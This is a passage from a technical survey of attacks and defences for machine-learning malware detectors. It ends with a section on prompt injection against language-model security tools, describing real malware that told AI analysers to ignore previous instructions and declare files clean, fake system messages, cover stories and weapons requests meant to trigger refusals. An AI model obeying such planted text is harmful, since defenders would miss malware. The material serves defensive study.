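A limit of 128 bytes matters for some attacks. Huang and colleagues found that 83% of the matches from a set of handwritten detection rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so editing those bytes would defeat most of the rules. But the median certificate on the first dataset, 137 bytes, amounts to only 0.06% of a file. Three benign strings of 50 characters each take up 150 bytes, so even the disguise in the toy example could exceed the limit.

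Real attacks often alter files far beyond the certified range. Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del against six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, and four of them produced files well outside that range. RS-Del still reduced the success rate of four of the six compared with an unprotected model. This evidence is useful but experimental, so a new attack could overturn it without contradicting the certificate.

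The vendor can also strengthen the guarantee for malware by weakening it for benign files. If RS-Del flags a file even when only a minority of its copies look malicious, the median certificate for malware grows to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. This is reasonable if the vendor worries about missed threats, but not if it expects attacks that cause false alarms.

### Watching for repeated tests and deferring doubtful cases

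A malware author who has to find an evasive file by trial and error submits many similar files, and query monitors are designed to detect this pattern. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes a common design, which stores recent queries and measures the average distance between each new query and the k most similar stored ones. If the average is below a threshold, the monitor treats the new query as part of an attack.

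Suppose the toy detector's monitor uses k = 2 and a threshold of 2, and the author submits the malicious program with one, two and then three strings. The third version is one string away from the second and two from the first. The average distance is 1.5, which is below the threshold, so the monitor raises an alarm. The third version is also the first to pass the detector, so the alarm is useful only if the detector withholds its answer.

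Software developers can trigger the same alarm by submitting successive builds of a harmless program. *MalProtect* (2023), which claims to be the first such defence for malware detectors, combines several indicators of an attack instead of relying on similarity alone.

Query monitoring can only help against an attacker who lacks inside knowledge and has to test files where the vendor can see them. It does nothing against someone who uses the model's weights to work out how to disguise a file, tests the file on a surrogate model or runs the product offline. An attacker could also split the queries among several accounts, if each account is monitored separately, or send enough unrelated files between tests to push the earlier queries out of the monitor's limited storage. Monitoring can still make an online scanner harder to attack, and a vendor can add it without retraining the detector.

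Another approach is to let the detector decide only the clear cases. *EGAMA-RC* (Nti, 2026) uses signs of doubt, such as low confidence and disagreement between models, in combination to choose which samples need further review. Across three malware datasets, the system decided 93.12% of samples automatically and got 0.136% of those wrong. At the company that encounters 100,000 new files a day, the remaining 6.88% would be 6,880 files, far too many for a team that can investigate 100 alerts a day. The error rate is also an average over test samples, whereas an attacker would look for disguises that make the system confidently wrong.

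### A detector that adapts to new malware

A defence has to keep working when the vendor retrains the detector to keep up with changes in malware, known as concept drift. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tests this on AdvDA, a detector trained on a large set of older labelled files and a small set of newer ones to represent the two sets in similar ways.

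The older malware dated from March to May 2024. For each month from July to November, the researchers updated the detector with 500 labelled files from that month and tested it on malware from the next. The benign files had no dates, so the researchers assumed that benign software did not change. They measured performance at false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

AdvDA converts each program into an image before classifying it. In one attack, the attacker knew all the model's parameters and changed each pixel value by at most 2 or 8 out of 255. The other, MalGuise, altered the program itself by redirecting some of its function calls through added code that doesn't change what the program does. This attacker didn't know the model but used the model's scores to decide which calls to redirect.

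The table shows results for an undefended detector and four kinds of adversarial training, averaged over the months and false-positive rates. The last column is a rough estimate of how much malware the detector would still catch if every malware author used MalGuise, calculated by multiplying the detection rate by the share of attacks that fail.

| Extra training on | Success of larger pixel changes | Success of altered programs | Detection of unaltered malware | Detection under MalGuise |
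|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 61% |
| Smaller pixel changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 57% |
| Larger pixel changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 52% |
| Altered programs, newer malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 66% |
| Altered programs, older and newer malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 30% |

Training on the smaller pixel changes cut their success rate from 100% to 3.2%, but larger changes still succeeded about three quarters of the time. Training on pixel changes gave little or no protection against altered programs, and training on altered programs gave none against pixel changes. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the threat as well as the model.

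The detector that altered programs evaded least often was also the least useful. Training it on altered versions of both older and newer malware reduced the evasion rate to 3.2%, but it then caught less than a third of unaltered malware. Each update also took 18.4 hours instead of 0.24. Training on altered versions of only the newer malware took 0.76 hours per update and hardly affected detection.

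MalGuise is stronger evidence of danger than the image attack because it is closer to what a malware author could use. An image of this kind usually represents the bytes of a file, so small changes to every pixel could mean rewriting most of the program, and nobody showed that the result would run. The image attack's 100% success rate is still evidence of weaknesses in the model. The gain from training against MalGuise is uncertain, since the undefended detector's 12.9% had a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points across the months.

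For future work, Li and colleagues suggest running two models, each trained against one of the two attacks, and flagging a file if either model does. An attacker would have to fool both. But if each model flagged 1% of benign files, the pair could flag up to 2%, so the vendor might have to raise both thresholds and lose some of the added protection.

### When the attacker learns about the defence

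Defences that perform well when introduced often fail against attacks designed for them. Huang and colleagues report that researchers defeated six of nine defences accepted for a major 2018 machine learning conference months before it began, and that other researchers circumvented thirteen more soon afterwards. Those cases come from machine learning in general, but Rosenberg and colleagues also cite successful attacks on security tools protected by defences that had worked on images.

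A common reason is that a defence makes successful attacks harder to find but doesn't prevent them. Suppose the toy detector counts benign strings only in complete groups of three, with a weight of −2.7 per group. An attacker who adds one string sees that the score is still 2.5 and may conclude that strings don't matter. An attacker who knows the rule adds three and passes at −0.2, exactly as before, and every other disguise that worked without the defence still works too.

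Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, defend a malware detector by storing a sample's features less precisely when the model is uncertain about it, and by consulting a second model that uses simpler features. They report that attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time against this defence and 28.6% of the time against adversarial training, and that the defence increased the detector's running time by a factor of 1.76.

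Chaudhary and Doppalpudi recognise the risk that a defence merely hides gradients. They assume an attacker who knows the defence and use an approximation that lets gradient attacks work through the rounding. But they attribute the defence's strong result against one attack to disrupted gradients, which is a reason to test it with attacks that need no gradients as well.

They describe their method as 5.7 times as efficient as adversarial training, but adversarial training mainly slows down training, and the finished model can run as fast as an ordinary one. Their own defence slows down the processing of every file. They also define clean accuracy as the share of benign samples classified correctly. Taken literally, their figure of 91% means a false-positive rate of 9%, or about 9,000 false alarms a day at the company with 100,000 new files. The undefended model scored 91.4%, so the defence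 did not cause most of these errors.

### What a fair test includes

To compare two defences fairly, researchers should set each detector's threshold so that both flag the same share of benign files, then report how much unaltered malware each catches. Otherwise a defence can look robust only because it flags more files of every kind. The false-positive rate should also be acceptable to users. Even the 0.5% rate in the study by Li and colleagues would mean about 500 false alarms a day at that company.

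An attack's success rate also depends on which malware is tested. If a detector catches only the most obvious malware, the attacker has only difficult samples to disguise, and the success rate falls. Li and colleagues therefore attacked only malware that all nine of their models detected. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves mostly easy-to-detect malware, between 54 and 541 files per test. The success rates may therefore understate what an attacker would achieve with the rest.

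The altered samples have to be working files, messages or traffic, and researchers should check that the attack itself is strong enough. MalGuise succeeded only 12.9% of the time against AdvDA. Before relying on that result, Li and colleagues ran the attack on another detector, MalConv, where it succeeded more than 90% of the time. Without that check, the low rate could have been due to a fault in their copy of the attack.

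A defence should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works and tries to get around it, as Carlini and colleagues require. If the defence relies on a secret, the test can withhold the secret but should reveal everything else. For a query monitor, the attacker should know how it measures similarity and space the queries accordingly. For adversarial training, the attacker should try changes outside the set used in training and also search that set more thoroughly.

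Li and colleagues fixed the false-positive rates and altered real programs, but even their study did not combine all of these conditions. Its white-box attacker knew everything about the model but produced only altered images, while its MalGuise attacker produced programs but knew only the type of features and the scores. A malware author who had read about the defence could look for program changes missing from its training, and a vendor cannot infer from the 5.1% success rate how often that would work.

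## Defences for training data, model secrecy and availability

Adversarial training, such as training a detector on disguised malware, helps little if the attacker has supplied part of the training data. Wu and colleagues note that it can work well against evasion and still fail against a backdoor. It also does not stop attackers from copying or overloading the model.

### Deciding which training data to trust

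A vendor can start by recording the provenance of each training sample (where it came from, who submitted it, and who or what labelled it). If the vendor also stores a hash of each file, a short number computed from its contents, it can detect later changes to the file. These records can expose a dishonest employee who relabels malware, but not a clean-label attack, because its labels are correct.

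Provenance can still make a clean-label attack harder. In the version of the toy detector that learns its threshold, the attacker needed 39 packed installers to get a malicious program through. If the vendor accepts at most ten files per submitter, the attacker needs four accounts. However, the vendor would also ignore 490 files from an honest software company that submits 500 of its own programs. After an attack, the vendor can use what Vassilev and colleagues call poison forensics to trace an error back to the training samples responsible. It can then use provenance records to find what else came from the same source.

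The vendor can also reject samples that make the detector worse. Nelson and colleagues proposed a method called RONI, in which the vendor adds a sample, retrains, and leaves the sample out if accuracy falls. This suits the dictionary attack, because each attack message contains tens of thousands of words and affects a lot of ordinary mail. But RONI protects only the decisions that the vendor checks. If all the trusted malware scores 2.5, RONI accepts all 39 packed installers, because raising the threshold from 0 to 0.70 causes no mistakes on trusted files. It also accepts backdoor poison if no trusted file contains the trigger.

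Robust statistics limit how far a few samples can move the model, without anyone having to identify the bad ones. Training with a trimmed loss, for example, ignores the samples that the model fits worst. For their network monitor, Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the measurements from their median. A few days of erratic measurements can greatly increase the variance but hardly affect the median absolute deviation.

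When several companies train a shared detector, the central server can likewise leave out updates that differ too much from the rest, but Vassilev and colleagues report that motivated attackers can design harmful updates that stay within the limits.

### Two defences for the traffic monitor

In the ten-day traffic monitor, the attacker raised the threshold by sending traffic equal to 95% of the current threshold every day. The vendor could set the threshold at 1.5 times the median of the last ten accepted days instead of the mean. Or it could keep the mean but store one trusted example, a past theft with a daily total of 170, and refuse to train on any day that would raise the threshold to 170 or more. The table gives the threshold in each case.

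| Day | Mean | Median | Mean with trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| 2 | 156.4 | 150.0 | 156.4 |
| 3 | 163.7 | 150.0 | 163.7 |
| 4 | 172.0 | 150.0 | 163.7 |
| 5 | 181.5 | 150.0 | 163.7 |
| 6 | 192.3 | 181.9 | 163.7 |
| 7 | 204.8 | 213.8 | 163.7 |

The median keeps the threshold at 150 for five days. Then attack days make up half of the monitor's memory, the median jumps, and a total of 200 passes on day 7, as it did with the mean. A median protects against a minority of bad samples, but this attacker supplies every new sample. A longer memory only delays the result. With a thirty-day memory, a total of 200 passes on day 17 with the median and day 18 with the mean.

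With the trusted example, a total of 200 never passes. The attacker could use smaller totals to push the threshold closer to 170, but not beyond it. But the monitor can't distinguish an attack from ordinary growth, so once the company's normal traffic averages more than about 113 units, the monitor stops adapting until someone replaces the example.

### Filtering out poisoned samples

Backdoor poison is harder to filter because it does no visible harm until the trigger appears. An attacker who can't control labels must hide the trigger in benign samples. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) therefore group the benign training samples by their most important features, which tends to put samples sharing a trigger together in small groups. They assume that the largest group is clean and train a model on that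 group and the malware. They then repeatedly add the groups that the model fits best and retrain, until 80% of the groups are included.

Severi and colleagues tested this on botnet traffic with up to 5% of the training data poisoned. After they discarded the remaining groups, the attack succeeded between 0% and 6.45% of the time. The detector's false-positive rate was between 0.02% and 0.21%, and its F1 score was between 86% and 97%. Discarding a fifth of the groups also removes unusual but genuine traffic, so they tried keeping the suspicious samples and replacing their most important features with values from trusted groups. For one type of model, this kept the false-positive rate at or below 0.08%, but the attack succeeded up to 11% of the time.

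These figures are for a conspicuous trigger. More of the poisoned data got past the defence when the trigger imitated normal traffic, although that attack was weaker to begin with.

*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, from October 2026, measures this trade-off on Windows malware. It poisons 1% of the training data, then filters the data with Isolation Forest, which splits samples at random and treats those isolated after few splits as outliers. The table shows results on recent 64-bit programs for an attacker who hides the trigger in benign files that resemble malware. Its success rates are for models trained without the filter.

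| Values the attacker gives the trigger | Attack success | Poisoned files the filter finds |
|---|---|---|
| The rarest ones | 99% | 100% |
| Values with little influence that occur together | 99% | 10% |
| High values, at the 95th percentile | 93% | 29% |
| Benign-looking values that occur together | 72% | 3% |
| Values from typical benign files | 67% | 0% |

An evaluation that used only the rarest values would make the filter look perfect. An attacker who knows about the filter can switch to the second row and lose almost nothing. Two other filters performed somewhat better or worse but had the same weakness.

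The study does not report how many benign files the filter removed, but the filter's setting gives a rough idea. It removes 2% of the samples it examines, so when it finds no poison, all the samples it removes are clean. The experiment altered only feature values, so it doesn't show that an attacker could build a file to match every altered sample.

A vendor who wants a guarantee against poisoning can divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and take a majority vote. Each poisoned sample then influences only one model. If 140 of 250 models classify a file as malicious, the attacker needs at least 15 poisoned samples to remove the majority. But Severi and colleagues report that on a standard image dataset, 250 parts protected half of the decisions against only nine added or removed samples, while attacks on malware detectors use hundreds or thousands. Severi and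 colleagues also rule out such methods for security tools because the methods degrade the detector too much.

### Removing a backdoor from a trained model

A company that receives a finished model may have no training data to filter. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, search the model itself for a trigger. For each traffic feature, they look for the smallest change that makes the model classify most attack traffic as benign.

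Clean models have sensitive features too, so the defence compares the results with those from a second model trained on a small trusted dataset. In one test, the poisoned feature ranked 21st by sensitivity alone but first after the comparison. In another, it ranked a close second, so an analyst might have to check several candidates.

Spelter and colleagues then disable the neurons that respond most strongly to the trigger and retrain the model briefly on clean traffic. The table shows how often the trigger disguised password-guessing attacks.

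| Training data poisoned | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 1% |

The exception at 0.005% shows why the repair needs testing before anyone relies on it. Spelter and colleagues report that the repaired model still performed well on clean traffic, but they don't give its false-positive rate. They used only one dataset, and they altered traffic statistics rather than packets.

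The defence loses no training data but requires clean data, and how easily a vendor can get clean data is disputed. Severi and colleagues argue that it is expensive in security because experts have to check the samples. They tested a different repair method that also needs clean data. With a clean set equal to 5% of the training data, the method reduced the attack's success rate from about 65% to 30%, but 1% was too little to stop the attack.

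Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. Suppose 1% of benign files contain a string added by one popular installer. The detector may learn to associate the string with harmless software, and a malware author could copy it. The data would look the same if an attacker had planted those files. To tell the two cases apart, the vendor needs information from outside the data, such as who submitted the files.

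### Keeping the model and its data secret

Query limits slow down attempts to copy a model. Suppose a linear detector has 2,568 features that can take any value, and each attacker is limited to 1,000 queries a day. An attacker who sees exact scores needs 2,569 queries to copy it, which takes three days. One who sees only decisions needs about 25,680 queries, which takes 26 days. Limits do much less against evasion, since the three-string disguise takes only three queries.

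Both measures also hinder legitimate users. A software company that wants to check 3,000 files before a release would also have to wait three days. Hiding scores prevents analysts from examining the most suspicious files first, and a developer whose program is wrongly flagged can't see how close it is to passing. A vendor could give scores only to customers it knows, but an attacker may pose as one, or open ten accounts and finish the 26-day job in under three days.

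A vendor can monitor queries for signs that a customer is copying the model, such as an unusually large number of files that score near the threshold. This is difficult because so few customers are copiers. If ten of 100,000 customers are copying the model and the vendor wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag about 1,000 honest customers. Blocking everyone flagged would be unreasonable, so the vendor would have to investigate them or merely slow their queries.

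Vassilev and colleagues advise caution in relying on query limits and monitoring, because well-resourced attackers can get around them. Neither helps if the whole detector runs on the attacker's computer. The vendor could keep part of the model on its servers, but customers would then lose some protection while offline.

Differential privacy protects training data by adding randomness to training so that no single record has much effect on the result. In its basic form, it ensures that removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. This limits how well an attacker can tell whether a particular email was in a spam filter's training set. Differential privacy doesn't prevent model extraction, and several studies found that it failed to hide general facts about the training data.

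A small ε usually lowers accuracy, so organisations often choose a large one. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US census, which used 19.61. At that value, the guarantee would allow one person's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of more than 300 million, so they recommend also testing how much information a model actually leaks. Retraining weakens the guarantee further because the ε values add up. If a vendor retrains weekly with ε = 1 and keeps the same email in the data, the total ε after a year is 52.

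### Keeping the detector available

Time and size limits stop a few difficult inputs from occupying the detector. In the earlier example, each of a spammer's images took a second to scan, so one image a second filled the mail scanner's time. If the mail server gives each sender at most 10% of that time, the spammer's messages wait, leaving 90% for other mail. A spammer using ten senders could still fill the scanner's time, and a publisher whose newsletters contain many pictures would face delays.

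How the scanner handles files over the size limit matters as much as the limit itself. If it passes every file over 100 megabytes unread, a malware author can get malware through by padding the file past that size, but if it blocks them all, people can't receive large legitimate files.

An overloaded detector can also fall back on simpler rules, such as known signatures. Suppose the model catches 95% of malware, the rules catch 60%, and the model is overloaded for a tenth of the day. On average, the system still catches 91.5%. But an attacker who causes the overload can send malware during it, when the system is expected to catch only 60%. Holding suspicious files until the model recovers avoids this but delays some legitimate files.

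If an attacker floods analysts with 1,950 alerts by using well-known malware, the security software could group those alerts by malware family. If they form 20 groups, analysts have those and the usual 50 alerts to examine, which is within their limit of 100. But they could then miss a real intrusion that uses malware from one of the groups.

To prevent a mass false alarm, the product could ask a person to confirm before it quarantines a file that has been on more than 100 of a company's computers for over a month. The vendor can also test each update on known system files and release it first to 1% of the computers. A mistake that would have disabled 5,000 computers would then disable about 50. However, the staged release leaves the other computers without the update's protection for longer, and the confirmation rule would delay the quarantine of widespread malware that has gone unnoticed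 for a month.

The case for these measures rests mostly on ordinary engineering and arithmetic like this. The index by Vassilev and colleagues includes attacks that waste computation, but their chapter on predictive models has no section on mitigating them, as it does for evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks.

### Checking models and libraries from outside

A supplier can sign a model file so the buyer can check that nobody has changed it since. If someone adds a weight of −5 to the toy detector after delivery, the signature no longer matches. Wu and colleagues describe similar fingerprints for detecting changes to a model already installed on a device. But if a compromised library inserted the weight during training, the supplier would sign the backdoored model. Vassilev and colleagues consider such attacks hard to prevent, partly because randomness in training makes it difficult to verify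 that the program did what it should.

Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, observes a model as it runs, whereas scanning looks for dangerous code in the model file before anyone loads it. ModelShield traces each operating system request to the step of loading or running the model that caused it. It then looks for harmful sequences, such as reading a private key and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address. The table compares ModelShield with four other tools on 84 files labelled malicious and 252 benign ones.

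| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught | Benign files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | allows only expected functions | 84 | 51 |
| ModelAudit | scans for dangerous content | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | scans for dangerous content | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | scans for dangerous content | 75 | 16 |
| ModelShield | observes behaviour | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield missed 37 files, but 23 of them did nothing harmful when run, and most of those 23 only printed a message. Another nine needed missing software or a different operating system. Whether a harmless demonstration counts as malicious depends partly on the definition. A scanner is the better choice for a company that wants to block every file with suspicious code, but a platform that can't review many false alarms has reason to prefer ModelShield.

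In a separate check of 10,000 uploaded models, the scanners together flagged 565, of which only eight were malicious. ModelShield caught five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their malicious code ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

ModelShield also caught all 29 published tricks for evading scanners, but their inventors weren't targeting ModelShield specifically, so this isn't an adaptive test. Ali and Case acknowledge that code that waits for a certain time or input may not run during the analysis. The median analysis takes 12.3 seconds, but slow cases raise the mean to 17.8 seconds, so one copy of the tool can check about 4,900 models a day. In later use, ModelShield caught one malicious model within an hour of upload, but people had already downloaded it 126 times.

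### Which attacks have a tested defence

The table lists the main attacks by stage and goal, with the kind of test used to support each defence. "Argument only" means the defence is supported by reasoning alone.

| Stage and goal | Main attack | Defence | Attacker the defence assumes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, integrity | clean-label backdoor | filtering the data, or repairing the model | adds a few samples but can't choose labels | mainly feature-vector tests; weak against triggers chosen to blend in |
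| Training, integrity, through a supplier | malicious code in a model file | signing, scanning, observation | can publish a model and knows the scanners | end-to-end tests on real uploads |
| Training, availability | dictionary attack on a spam filter | rejecting samples that reduce accuracy | adds messages but can't alter the trusted mail | laboratory tests on email |
| Training, confidentiality | poisoning that makes the training data easier to infer | differential privacy | adds data, then queries the model | no security test; poor results for general facts about the data |
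| Deployment, integrity | evasion | adversarial training, monotone models, secret keys | makes only the expected changes, or lacks the key | end-to-end and some adaptive tests; Gmail uses a key in production |
| Deployment, availability | slow inputs and alert floods | limits, fallback rules, grouping of alerts | sends many inputs from few accounts | argument only |
| Deployment, confidentiality | model extraction | query limits, hidden scores, monitoring | lacks the weights and must query the vendor | argument only |
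| Retraining, integrity | gradually raising a threshold | a trusted example that each update must still flag | adds accepted data but can't alter the example | toy calculation |
| Retraining, availability | an update that blocks a system file | tests on known files, gradual release, human review | influences training but not the release process | argument only |
| Retraining, confidentiality | comparing answers before and after an update | differential privacy over all updates | queries successive versions | argument only |

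Defences against evasion have the strongest evidence, probably because researchers can test them with a single model and a set of files. Testing an availability defence requires a whole system with queues and analysts, and testing a retraining defence requires months of data. A defence supported by "argument only" is therefore not necessarily weak. Staged releases may well work better than many defences with published results, but nobody can compare them without a test.

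Some of these defences conflict. Frequent retraining helps a detector recognise new malware, but it gives a poisoner more chances to add data. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, study a vendor that has analysts inspect the samples that differ most from the existing training data (500 in most of the experiments) and adds such samples to the next training set. An attacker can exploit this by submitting harmless files with a trigger that makes them look unusual. The analysts will correctly label them benign, and the vendor will train on them.

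The same selection can also hinder the attacker later. To succeed, triggered malware has to fool the detector and stay out of the 500 files that analysts inspect, about 8% of the Windows files in the test month. Yang and colleagues assume that every sample added in retraining is poisoned, so their experiments can't measure how often an attacker's files would be chosen ahead of unpoisoned ones.

An outlier filter discards the unusual samples that this vendor wants to learn from. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* found this problem in a detector that looks up stored examples of traffic. The filter removed genuine records of rare attacks, including worms, and the first version of the defence failed to restore the detector's performance at any poisoning rate from 1% to 30%. The vendor could instead hold unusual samples for a month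 while it checks their source, but its detector would then be a month behind on the newest malware.

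## Language models used as security tools

The detectors in the earlier sections turn a sample into numbers before a model classifies it. Some newer security tools instead pass text from the sample to a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, and prompt it for a verdict or an explanation. VirusTotal's Code Insight summarises what a piece of code does, and Microsoft's Copilot in Defender analyses suspicious files. Other tools use logs and alerts to summarise incidents or recommend a response. *Taint-Based Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (2025) cites studies in which language models outperformed or supplemented conventional methods of finding malicious open-source packages.

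Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes how language models came to be used in reverse engineering, which means finding out what a compiled program does. Early tools explained code to an analyst, while later ones let a model operate the analysis software itself, sometimes with permission to run commands on the computer.

### Instructions inside the evidence

A language model receives its instructions and the material to analyse as one piece of text. The vendor writes the instructions, such as a request to decide whether a file is malicious, but the rest of the text comes from the file's author. If the author includes the sentence "Report this file as harmless", the model may follow it.

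*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines prompt injection as causing a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. The injection is indirect if the instructions arrive in outside material, such as an email or a code repository, rather than from the user. Jailbreaking means getting a model to violate its safety rules. Prompt injection can be used to do this, but a malware author usually only wants the model to classify the malware as harmless.

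*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that visitors to a website choose many of the values in its logs, including the address they request and any username they try. An intruder can therefore put instructions for a language model into the same request that carries the attack, with almost no extra effort, and the defender's logging system will store them.

An injected instruction works only if the model interprets it as an instruction and acts on it. Evasion by altered features doesn't depend on this. Three benign strings lower the toy detector's score by 2.7 whatever they mean, and a request to pass the file changes the score only if it happens to count as a benign string.

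A false cover story falls between prompt injection and evasion. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added text to malware presenting it as a legitimate security product, without giving the model any instructions. They call this indirect prompt injection "by channel", because the text reaches the model in the same way as injected instructions, but acknowledge that the mechanism differs. The model follows the vendor's instructions and reaches the wrong verdict from false evidence. Under Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's definition, this is better described as evasion than as injection.

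The same edit also affected Windows Defender, a conventional product. Defender had detected 39 of the 50 original Windows programs, but it missed ten of those 39 after the edit. Choi and colleagues attribute this to changes in the files' structure, since Defender does not interpret the story.

### A record for text addressed to an AI analyst

Suppose an attacker adds a comment to a malicious script, asking any AI analyst to report the script as harmless. The following record describes this attack using the seven fields of Rosenberg and colleagues.

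| Characteristic | Entry | How well the field works |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | black-box | well, though the attacker must expect a language model to read the script |
| Training-set access | none | well |
| Goal | integrity | well for a false verdict; a refusal to analyse the script would be availability |
| Targeted phase | inference | well |
| Targeting | label-targeted, "benign" | poorly if the tool writes a summary or takes an action |
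| Perturbed features | text in a comment | poorly, because it omits what the text asks for |
| Attack's output | end-to-end | well, since a comment doesn't affect how the script runs |

The record is also designed for attacks in which the attacker alters the sample that the detector will misjudge. This suits the toy detector, which scores each file separately. But a language model may read several files or log entries together, so text in one could change its verdict on another. The relevant capability is control over something the model will read, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call an attacker who has it an "external-content adversary". A useful record would include the resource the attacker controls and how it reaches the model.

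An attack's success is harder to define when the model writes free text than when it picks a label. In one of Pandey and Bhujang's tests, a model summarised log entries that described attacks and contained injected text. The injected text never made the model state a "benign" label, but 96% of the summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. Someone checking only for wrong labels would have recorded every injection as a failure.

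The harm also depends on what the tool is allowed to do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can change a database. If an injected comment contains an instruction to delete an alert, a tool that only writes summaries can't carry it out, but one that manages alerts can. Both attacks have the same seven-field record, so the record needs another field for the tool's permissions.

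*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) proposes a different set of seven components: carrier, delivery vector, concealment, context-break, privilege escalation, payload and return channel. McHugh argues that labels should be based on what the attacker wants the model to do, because many wordings can produce the same action. His components describe the injected text in more detail but leave out the attacker's knowledge and access to training data, so the two records complement each other.

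### NIST's generative branch and the goal of misuse

Vassilev and colleagues put attacks on generative models in a separate branch of the NIST taxonomy. They keep availability, integrity and privacy as goals and add misuse, which means getting around a model's restrictions to use it for harm. They list indirect prompt injection under the first three goals, but under misuse they list only prompt injection in general.

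A language model that labels files as malicious or benign is a generative model doing a predictive model's job, so attacks on it can fall under either branch of the index. The index lists indirect prompt injection only under generative AI and evasion only under predictive AI. The comment in the script belongs in the generative branch, but the cover story, which gives no instructions, is closest to evasion. Recording the type of model and the task separately would be clearer.

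Misuse is usually not the goal of an attack on a defensive tool. A malware author who wants a false verdict is attacking the tool's integrity and doesn't need forbidden information from it. Misuse would be the goal if someone with access to a malware-analysis assistant persuaded it to help make malware harder to detect. That person could ask the assistant directly instead of planting text in a file.

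Attacks are harder to classify when the tool can act. For example, text in a sample might make an agent use its command access to attack another computer. The NIST index would place this under integrity, or under privacy, which includes an entry for "compromising connected resources". It seems reasonable to record misuse as well, because the most important defence here is limiting what the agent can do, and a more accurate verdict on the sample would not undo the harm.

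### Malware that carried such text

The June 2025 Check Point report describes a program that somebody in the Netherlands uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal. The program, which its author called Skynet, seemed unfinished because it printed stolen data to the screen instead of sending it anywhere. It contained text telling a model to ignore its previous instructions and reply that it had found no malware. Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, after making sure the models could do no damage. Both ignored the order and continued the analysis.

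The Hacker News (2025) reported in December on a package in npm, the public library of JavaScript code, that imitated a popular code-checking tool and had 18,988 downloads. The package stole passwords and keys, and it contained an unused string with the claim that the code was legitimate. Koi Security, which found the string, doesn't know whether it ever fooled a security tool, but Koi's own AI-based scanner flagged the package because of it.

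In June 2026, a campaign known as Hades put text aimed at AI scanners into Python packages. According to Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026), it affected 37 package files across 19 packages, and SC Media reports that these included genuine bioinformatics software. The analyses disagree about what the text was for. Endor Labs describes a long comment containing an imitation jailbreak and a request for instructions for biological and nuclear weapons. Zscaler cites an analysis by the company StepSecurity that describes the text as an instruction to the model to declare the package clean. Zscaler lists two variants of the file, so the analysts may have examined different ones.

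A request to declare the package clean is an integrity attack. The request for weapons instructions looks like misuse, but it is an availability attack that exploits the model's safety rules. The attacker would gain from a refusal because the model might then stop before reaching the malware. If the surrounding software treats a refused file as clean, the system still misses the malware.

There is little evidence that the Hades text worked. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* mentions that a chat with Anthropic's Fable model paused after a user gave it the file, but calls this unscientific. According to an analysis quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026), the trick is practical against tools that feed the start of a file straight to a model, but signatures and behavioural rules still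 work.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt in a Mac program, which it links with high confidence to a cluster of North Korea-aligned activity. The program contained 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and similar failures, apparently to make an AI agent abandon its analysis. The messages imitate the format that AI analysis tools use to present samples to a model, so the malware's author knew or guessed that format as well as expecting a language model to read the program. SentinelLABS reports no test of whether the messages worked.

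These cases show that malware authors have tried the method, but not how often it succeeds. The cases probably over-represent failures, since researchers are more likely to find text that didn't stop their tools.

### Controlled tests on malware analysers

Choi and colleagues tested three models on Windows programs. The models received only evidence extracted from the files, such as imported functions, metadata and readable strings. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 35 of the 50 original programs malicious, and the main comparison used those 35. A plain order to classify the file as benign changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign, but the cover story changed 30.

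| Model | Windows malware rated benign | Windows malware rated anything but malicious | Linux malware rated benign | Linux malware rated anything but malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

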